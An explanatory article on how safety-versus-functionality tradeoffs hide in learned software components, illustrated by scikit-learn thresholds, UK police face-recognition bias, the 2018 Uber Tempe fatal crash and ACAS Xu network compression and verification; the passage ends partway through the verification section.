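# Hidden engineering tradeoffs when AI components are added to software: functionality against safety and security

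## How a learned component can hide a choice between function and safety

Many software systems now contain a learned component, which gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include spam filters, programs that match faces in police databases, and the large language models behind office assistants. Learned components do things that hand-written code does badly or cannot do at all. They also make mistakes, and engineers can often reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of another, or by making the system slower or more annoying to use. Somebody therefore chooses how much safety or security to trade for function. In older kinds of software that choice tends to appear in a requirements document, but with a learned component it can end up in a training set, a test score or a single number in a settings file.

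A default setting in scikit-learn, a programming library for training and running models, can hide this choice. A model that sorts medical scans into "needs a doctor" and "does not" gives each scan a probability between 0 and 1. The library's standard command converts that probability into a yes or a no at 0.5 unless the programmer changes the setting. Scikit-learn's *Post-hoc tuning the cut-off point of decision function* warns that this default "may not be optimal for the task at hand". The library's user guide, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, separates predicting the chance of rain tomorrow from deciding whether to take an umbrella. A programmer who keeps the default makes the second kind of decision without noticing. If the probabilities are accurate, a cut-off of 0.5 treats a missed tumour as exactly as bad as a needless second look. Hardly anyone believes the two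 are equally bad, yet the software applies that judgment with no record that anyone chose it.

### Terms, and what makes a tradeoff hidden

Functionality is what a system does for its users, including its speed, its range of tasks and freedom from interruption. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm caused by accidents, errors or unintended behaviour. It is a property of whole systems. The chapter *Safety* in a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine learning points out that a model harms nobody until it controls something, such as a vehicle, or a person acts on its output. Security is protection of the system and its data against attackers. Misreading a stop sign in fog is a safety problem, but misreading it because somebody has put stickers in carefully chosen places is a security problem, and the attacker will look for more such places.

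Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is safe or secure enough for its use. Engineers often set out the evidence in an assurance case, which is a structured written argument. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safeguards, and somebody has to accept it before the system goes into use.

A component that looks for danger can miss a dangerous case or raise a false alarm on a harmless one. The system acts when the component's score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold usually reduces misses but increases false alarms.

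Tradeoffs are acceptable in themselves. *Software Engineering for ML/AI* (2023), a set of Carnegie Mellon lecture slides, describes tradeoffs between accuracy and cost and between accuracy and interpretability. It quotes a team that knowingly left more accurate methods out of its product because the gains did not justify the engineering effort. A tradeoff is hidden when the people who bear the loss, or the people who approve the system, cannot see that anyone made it, even if the engineers know about it.

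### Six ways the choice drops out of sight

A reviewer can dispute a written rule, for example by asking why a program brakes for every object closer than 20 metres rather than 30. A learned component has no such rule, because its requirements are implicit in its training data. *Safety* states that models lack meaningful functional specifications, and a collection of examples has to stand in for one. If few of the training pictures contain a stop sign in fog, the developers have in effect required less of the component in fog, but a reviewer can't find that in any written requirement.

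Test scores can hide the choice by counting missed dangers and false alarms as equal errors. Ranking components by accuracy can then favor one that detects nothing. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are dangerous. A component that never raises an alarm misses all 100 but gets the other 9,900 cases right, for an accuracy of 99%. A component that catches 80 of the dangerous cases but raises 100 false alarms makes 120 errors, for an accuracy of 98.8%.

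An average over people can mislead in the same way. The UK's Police National Database lets officers compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a security camera image, with about 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the database's matching program, made by Cognitec, on a smaller collection. At a threshold of 0.80, 2.7% of searches for people who were not in the collection still returned somebody. The rate was 0.04% for White subjects and 9.9% for Black women.

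The same test puts numbers on a policy decision that sits in the system as a threshold. Police want leads from the program, and the harm to avoid is that an innocent person turns up as a suspect. So here, unlike in a hazard detector, the false alarm does the damage and a lower threshold buys function. The figures from the National Physical Laboratory are:

| Threshold | Searches that find the right person, when that person is in the collection | False matches, all subjects | False matches, Black women | False matches, White women |
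|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the lost leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. Neither the council nor the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, would tell the reporters which threshold is now in use. The ministry's *Summary* (2025) of the test suggests it is about 0.80 or lower, because the program finds the right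 person in over 99% of searches at the police's operating setting, and in the table that rate corresponds to thresholds in that range.

The published figures do not show how many useful leads police lost by raising the threshold. On the laboratory's photographs, even a threshold of 0.90 keeps 92% of the true matches. Searches with a result fell by three-quarters, which suggests either that most of the lost leads were false or that real police images score far lower than the test photographs. Police chiefs knew they were making a tradeoff, but the public did not learn of the test results until December 2025, more than a year later, and the people whose custody photographs make up the database had no say in it.

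A threshold can also become wrong when nobody changes it. The classic account of why is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google. Technical debt is Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the later work caused by moving quickly in software. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning builds up a kind of debt that is hard to detect in the code because it exists at the level of the whole system. A model mixes its inputs together, so a change to one input, a training setting or the selection of data can shift its behaviour everywhere, a principle they call "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A threshold set by hand for the old model may then be invalid for the new one. Other teams' programs may be reading the model's output without its owners' knowledge, and the shift affects those programs too. The researchers also criticise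 systems that store such values as bare numbers, with nothing to mark one as a decision threshold.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) measures the effect in a language model that predicts the outcomes of actions so that a system can reject the risky ones. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.23 for the original model, trained the model further and kept the threshold. Wrongful rejections rose from 1.7% to about 13%, although nobody had decided to make the system more restrictive. It allowed no actions it should have rejected. When the researchers chose a new threshold for the retrained model, it was between 0.42 and 0.46, and the model no longer did worse than one trained with a rival method. Some of the loss came from the extra training itself, since a control model with nothing to learn also did slightly worse.

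In many organisations the choice is already made when the software arrives. British police forces mostly buy face recognition from NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, according to UK Parliament POST, the research office that briefs members of parliament on science. Cognitec develops several series of algorithms that differ in speed, memory use and the size of the template, the stored description of a face, as Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* explains. A buyer gets whatever balance the supplier struck for that series. Thresholds arrive the same way. London's Metropolitan Police ran live face recognition at 0.6, the default in NEC's product, ID Tech Wire reported. In tests of that product a setting of 0.64 produced no false matches, and at 0.58 and below a significant imbalance between ethnic groups appeared. (Scores from different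 algorithms are not comparable, so NEC's 0.6 is not a laxer setting than Cognitec's 0.8.)

Finally, designers may tolerate a high error rate because they assume a person or some other safeguard will catch the errors. The Home Office's *Summary* relies on this assumption. It says a trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at every potential match and seek other evidence before anyone acts. The laboratory left operator review out of its evaluation, so its figures don't include an error rate for that check. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know a match is intelligence, not evidence, and that some made too few further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's account.

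Wilding and Boffey found that, by November 2025, British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, though nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026. Police detained Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although available surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

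### The exchange rate inside a threshold

A short formula brings the choice back into view. For a component that sorts cases into dangerous and harmless, the expected cost per case is

base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

The base rate is the share of cases that are dangerous. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that the component lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) credits a 2001 paper by Elkan with the practice of weighing the two errors by how serious each one is.

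In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 cases are dangerous, a base rate of 1%. At setting A, the component misses 5 dangerous cases (5%) and raises 800 false alarms (about 8.1% of the safe cases). At setting B, it misses 20 (20%) and raises 100 false alarms (about 1.0%). Moving from A to B therefore adds 15 misses and removes 700 false alarms, or about 47 for each extra miss. Choosing B makes sense only for someone who considers a miss less than about 47 times as bad as a false alarm, though the person who chose it may never have thought about that ratio. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the total harm is equivalent to 1,300 false alarms at A and 2,100 at B, so A is better. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the totals are 900 and 500, so B is better.

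The number of false alarms avoided for each extra miss depends on how common dangerous cases are, as well as on the component. If only 10 cases in 10,000 are dangerous and the error rates stay the same, moving from A to B avoids about 470 false alarms for each extra miss. Developers often use test sets in which dangerous cases are far more common than in actual use, because they need enough of them to measure performance. A setting that looks sensible on such a test set can produce too many false alarms or too many misses in actual use.

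When the score is an accurate probability, the threshold alone shows how many false alarms count as much as one miss. Acting is worthwhile once the probability of danger times the harm of a miss exceeds the probability of no danger times the harm of a false alarm. The best threshold is therefore the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two harms. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies this rule to alerts about computer intrusions in place of a fixed threshold of 0.5. It follows that a threshold *t* treats one miss as being as bad as (1 − *t*)/*t* false alarms. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not below it, counts a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At a threshold of 5%, the ratio is 19. This calculation doesn't work for the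 police program's scores, which measure similarity and are not probabilities, so an analyst has to count errors at two settings, as with A and B.

The hard part of choosing a threshold is setting the costs. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) works out thresholds for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. As the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, the best threshold falls from 0.381 to 0.218, with the detector unchanged. One honest response to such uncertainty is to publish results for a range of cost ratios, as *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) does for the allocation of donor kidneys, with seven ratios from 0.1 to 9. Staffing can also fix the threshold if reviewers can handle only so many alarms a day, and the budget then determines how missed cases are traded against false alarms. The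 formula also adds up costs that fall on different people, as when an officer gains a lead and someone else gets a visit from the police.

### When a test finds no failures

The formula needs error rates, but a test often finds no failures of the rare and serious kind, which does not mean their rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. By this "rule of three", no failures in *n* independent trials puts the failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder aimed at surgeons, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against calling a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. Supporting a claim of less than 1 failure in 100 takes 300 trials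 without a failure, and a claim of less than 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate and a poor estimate of it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such a cautious figure in a decision calculation may backfire. If one component has no failures in 300 trials and another has none in 3,000, the first has a bound ten times higher only because its test was shorter.

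The ceiling on the false match rate depends heavily on whether the searches are independent. At a threshold of 0.90, the National Physical Laboratory found no false matches in 3,914 searches, which by the rule gives a ceiling of about 1 in 1,300. But those searches used photographs of only 401 people, roughly ten each, and if one photograph of a person produces no false match, another probably won't either. Counting people instead of photographs raises the ceiling to about 1 in 130.

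The trials must also resemble real use, and here the difference is even larger. The test collection held about 180,000 images, compared with some 19 million in the police database, so a real search has around a hundred times as many chances of matching a lookalike. The test photographs were also mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many pictures from street cameras. No formula corrects for either difference. Security is the extreme case, because attackers design their inputs rather than drawing them at random from the test set. Testing a component on a thousand harmless documents reveals very little about how it will handle one written to make it fail.

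### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

The discussion so far takes the component as given, but a better design can often improve function and safety together. *Safety* borrows an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A valve that releases gas in time makes the tank safer, even with thinner walls. One software equivalent is a runtime guard, a simpler trusted mechanism that checks or overrides a learned component while it runs.

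A component's two error rates, plotted at each threshold, form a curve. Changing the threshold moves the system along this curve, reducing one error but increasing the other. A better model, better data or an added safeguard can move the curve itself. A new component that misses 5 of the 100 dangerous cases with only 100 false alarms is better than both A and B, however harmful a miss is.

The police program could have had a better tradeoff between function and safety sooner. In 2025 Cognitec was selling a newer version than the one in the database, Biometric Update reported, and Cognitec's false-match rate for the worst-affected group had fallen between 2018 and 2024. Keeping an old component is therefore also a choice, and it leaves even less of a record than setting a threshold does. The Home Office has since bought a replacement that, according to its *Summary*, police can use at settings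 with no significant difference between groups.

Somebody still has to choose the setting. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* (May 2026) reports that the Home Office has adopted the laboratory's recommended 0.64 for live face recognition, but that some forces use 0.6, police may go lower, and no legal standard fixes the figure. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026) promises new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog.

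## The 2018 Tempe crash: false alarms against emergency braking

A threshold can be a length of time as well as a score. In March 2018, the software driving an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, suppressed hard braking for one second whenever it detected an emergency. Uber wanted to keep the car from braking violently for false alarms, but the car also lost that second in real emergencies.

On the evening of 18 March the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across the street, according to WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents and issues recommendations but does not regulate.

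The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. It located objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, then classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". Such systems rely on machine learning, and Uber expected this one to make mistakes, so an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The one-second delay was an ordinary written rule that made up for errors in the software's perception.

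### The last six seconds

The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The software recognised that a collision was coming only 1.2 seconds before it happened. The NTSB reconstructed the interval from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
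| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
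| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room to steer around; the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; the delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed slightly before the impact only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

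The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. The goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to continue along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software was repeatedly left with a single position for her, which is not enough to work out a direction of movement. When a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software assumed that she was travelling along the lane with the traffic.

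### Braking limits and the one-second delay

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The deceleration limit is about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. Both limits made the ride smoother and kept any mistaken braking from being too violent.

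When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. In that time it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. If the danger remained, the software checked whether braking within both limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car braked up to the limits. If not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

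Together, these rules meant that the car would usually not brake hard in a real emergency. An emergency was by definition a situation that braking within the limits could not resolve, and after another second of driving the car had even less room. The second check would therefore usually fail too, unless the other person moved away or the software found a way around them. Beyond the limits, the operator had to handle the situation, but the software gave no alert when the delay began.

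The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how much each rule mattered in this crash. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the collision. Stopping from 43 mph at the permitted 7 metres per second squared takes about 27 metres, so the car could not have stopped in time. The limit on how fast braking could build up was more restrictive, because the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force and only 1.2 seconds remained. Braking immediately within both limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 31 and 35 mph. With the build-up limit Uber adopted after the crash, which is four times higher, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

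Removing the delay alone would have changed little that night, since the rule against braking to soften a crash would still have applied. The system lost the most time, 4.4 seconds, between detecting Herzberg and recognising the danger.

### Choices that relied on the operator

The Volvo came with its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could respond to pedestrians and bicyclists. Both switched off automatically when Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brake module could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Switching off Volvo's system avoided both problems but removed an existing runtime guard. No federal standard required automatic emergency braking at the time.

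Uber's software also did not assign a goal of crossing the road to people who were away from a crosswalk, though it might predict a crossing from their movement if it classified them as pedestrians continuously. The NTSB gives no reason for this omission. The feature may have been unfinished, although ignoring such crossings also keeps a car from slowing down for everyone who stands at the kerb. Uber knew that people crossed this way. Its training course prepared operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

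Until the autumn of 2017, two employees rode in each Uber test car, one watching the road and the other recording events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet to make recording simpler and gave both jobs to one person. It said this allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

All these choices relied on the person in the driver's seat to notice and act if the software misjudged a pedestrian's path, delayed braking or could not brake hard enough. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a background document from the same investigation, describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. Uber's procedures told operators to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake.

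The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. A person could therefore have prevented this crash, but Uber had little reason to rely on the operator to do so. According to research the NTSB cites, people are poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. This operator had already completed the route 73 times with the system driving.

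Uber also had more direct evidence that its operators got distracted. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its rule against using phones, even though it rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at them. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Removing the second employee left nobody in the car to notice that the first had stopped watching.

### What Volvo's braking might have done

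Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 versions of Herzberg's walking speed and angle based on the video. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This is a good argument against Uber's refusal to brake when it calculated that a crash was unavoidable, because a small error in the predicted path can be the difference between a crash and a near miss.

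The simulation probably overstates somewhat how well Volvo's system would have performed. It assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at constant speed. Volvo rated the system for pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when braking would have begun.

However, physical tests by others support the general result. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The European car-testing programme Euro NCAP found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology, travelling at up to 37 mph, could avoid an adult crossing the road. The standard car would therefore probably have done better than the test car.

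### The hazard of braking for nothing

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable. A car that brakes hard for no visible reason can throw its occupants forward and be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Rear-end collisions were thus the most common kind of crash in the fleet, but the NTSB does not say how many followed sudden braking.

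False alarms are a problem in finished products too. Truckinginfo reported that when US regulators proposed requiring automatic braking on heavy trucks, a truckers' association pointed to a federal investigation of 250,000 trucks whose braking systems might be misidentifying objects and stopping the trucks unexpectedly.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system under development. It objected because Uber had combined the delay with a policy of not braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and had also removed other layers of protection. It concluded that disabling Volvo's system without replacing its full capabilities had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

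Nothing in the investigation indicates that Uber compared the harm from false braking with the harm from braking late or not at all. The group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also responsible for safety.

A written comparison would have needed the inputs to the expected-cost formula: how often the software falsely detected emergencies, what happened when the car braked for them, and how often an operator took over in time when the danger was real. Uber could have estimated much of this from its recorded test drives.

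Such a comparison would probably have led to a less crude rule than a one-second delay in every situation. The delay matters more at higher speeds, because a car covers about 20 metres in a second at 45 mph but only 11 metres at 25 mph. Braking for a false alarm is also much less dangerous when nobody is close behind. The test car had rear-facing radars, so its software could in principle have braked sooner when the road behind was clear.

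The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

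Listing the operator first among the causes is questionable, since the NTSB itself calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. If a safeguard fails in a way that researchers have documented for decades, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the system to depend on it.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It removed the delay, allowed the system to brake to make a crash less severe, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. The new software keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and it accounts for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

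Volvo's warning and braking systems now stay on while Uber's system drives. Engineers solved the interference by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and worked out which system takes priority when both try to brake. Uber also went back to two employees in each car, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and created a separate safety department.

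Uber shortened the delay in steps and tested the effect before removing it completely. It reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms. Either the delay had prevented less false braking than Uber assumed, or the software had improved enough to make the delay unnecessary. But the result comes from driving at 25 mph or less, so it is weak evidence about false braking at 45 mph, where the software has to judge objects from farther away.

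Uber also simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided the crash. The result is encouraging, but Uber's engineers already knew which scene the software had to handle.

### A standard that tests for both errors

A safety metric that counts only one kind of error can encourage the other kind. California requires companies testing automated cars to report each year how often the driving system disengages, whether on its own or because the operator takes over. The NTSB, citing work by Koopman and Osyk, warned that a company could improve its figures by raising the threshold at which the system disengages, so that it keeps driving in riskier situations.

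The US standard for automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars covers both failing to brake and braking unnecessarily. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in 2024, which requires new light vehicles to have forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians. The braking must work at up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and up to 45 mph for pedestrians, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). In tests at increasing speeds, the car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian dummy.

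The standard also tests for false activation. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test equipment maker 4activeSystems, describes the two tests. In one, the car drives towards a flat steel plate in the road, like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it passes between two vehicles that are outside its path. A manufacturer therefore can't pass by making the brakes so sensitive that they react to everything, or by delaying them so long that they rarely react wrongly.

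The standard's tests for missed dangers cover stopped, slowing and slower-moving vehicles as well as standing, walking and crossing pedestrians, but its tests for false alarms cover only two scenes. By the rule of three, a few runs past a steel plate without false braking provide almost no evidence of how often the brakes will activate wrongly over millions of miles. The standard sets minimum requirements for both and leaves manufacturers to choose a setting between them, so it doesn't settle how many false alarms are acceptable for each crash avoided.

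In November 2024 NHTSA corrected details of its automatic emergency braking rule and denied most of the requests in petitions against it (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). A lawsuit and a regulatory freeze then left carmakers unsure when the rule would apply and in what form, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

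On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers to meet its automatic emergency braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that in preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is asking the public for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous to all road users.

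The disagreement is about how well the brakes must work, not whether cars will have them. Twenty manufacturers already put automatic emergency braking on nearly all the vehicles up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States, under a voluntary commitment described in IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). Extra time could help if engineers use it to reduce both kinds of error.

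## Aircraft collision avoidance: a smaller program against a checkable one

Uber's engineers surrounded a learned component with written rules, whereas researchers in aircraft collision avoidance proposed replacing a table of precomputed advice with neural networks about a thousandth of its size. The networks save memory but are much harder to check than the table.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second it takes the position and movement of another aircraft, the intruder, and gives one of five pieces of advice. "Clear of conflict" means carry on. The other four are weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right.

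The advice comes from a table that developers compute in advance. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes an encounter with seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. The table covers 120 million combinations of these and has five scores for each, one per piece of advice. The system finds the nearest combination and picks the advice with the best score. The scores already reflect a tradeoff between avoiding collisions and minimizing disruptive alerts.

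Those 600 million numbers take up more than 2 GB. Modern hardware can easily store that much, but certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so the researchers wanted a version that would run on older ones. They considered anything under 120 MB small enough. The 2 GB table was itself a compromise, since developers had already removed entries from a version 180 times larger.

### From 2 GB to 2.4 MB

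The researchers' first network needed only 2.4 MB. Each node in the network's layers adds up weighted values from the layer before and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. But the network took 50 times as long as the table to produce advice, so the researchers divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical separation times and five possible previous pieces of advice. Only one has to run for each encounter, which made the networks slightly faster than the table.

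Each small network has six hidden layers of 45 nodes and about 11,000 adjustable numbers. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the versions that other researchers use as a test case have 300 nodes each, 50 per layer, and the whole set takes less than 3 MB.

A network could copy the table's scores closely and still give different advice, because the two best scores are often nearly equal and a small error can change which one is best. The first network, trained with an ordinary error measure, matched the table's turning advice in only 72–74% of cases. Julian and colleagues then penalised errors more heavily if they could change which score was best, and agreement rose to 90–94%.

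Less obviously, this fix also weakened the effect of tuning. Developers tune ACAS Xu by adjusting the scores while it runs, for example to stop a strong alert from ending too early. The new training widened the gap between the best score and the next, so the same adjustments changed the networks' advice less than they changed the table's. The researchers discovered this when simulations showed too many reversals, where the advice switches direction. They retrained the networks with the adjustments included.

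Their simulations of 10 million encounters compare the table with three successive versions of the 45 networks:

| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| First networks | 1.85 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| After removing a sudden jump in the scores | 1.56 | 61.0% | 4.4% |
| After training with the adjustments | 1.45 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

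The first networks interrupted flights less often than the table but had a quarter more near-collisions. Each improvement in safety then came with more alerts. The final networks had about 20 fewer near-collisions than the table, out of nearly 1,500, a difference that may well be chance. They also had slightly fewer alerts and slightly more reversals.

### Advice between the tested points

A reviewer can go through a table entry by entry. Because the system uses the nearest entry for any position in between, this check also covers the positions that are not in the table. (In practice ACAS Xu combines scores from several likely positions to allow for sensor errors, which complicates the check but adds no new entries.)

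A network calculates a new answer for every position, so testing it at all 120 million points does not show what it will advise between them. Its advice there can be wrong without any test catching the error. It can also be better than the table's. In one simulated encounter, the networks gave an alert seven seconds before the table did and avoided a near-collision, which Julian and colleagues attribute to smoother behaviour between the points.

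The networks reproduce the tables least accurately where the advice matters most, even at the points stored in the tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed in 92–99% of cases where the tables give "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of cases where the tables call for a turn. An overall accuracy figure would hide this difference, since most encounters need no turn.

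The comparison probably exaggerates the danger. A weak left turn in place of a strong one counts as a disagreement but may still avoid a collision. Boniol and colleagues' tables also have more entries than the one in the 2018 paper, so some disagreement may come from comparing the networks with a different version of the tables.

### Proving a property step by step

Formal verification can check the gaps that testing leaves. It proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a range, while a test covers one input at a time. Katz and colleagues built a program called Reluplex to do this for neural networks and tried it on ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

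The first step is to state a property over a region of inputs. Their third property concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The intruder is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its heading differs from the aircraft's own by at least 3.10 radians, where π (about 3.14) would be exactly opposite.
- The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's is at least 960.

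In these networks the lowest score wins. The property is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score anywhere in this region.

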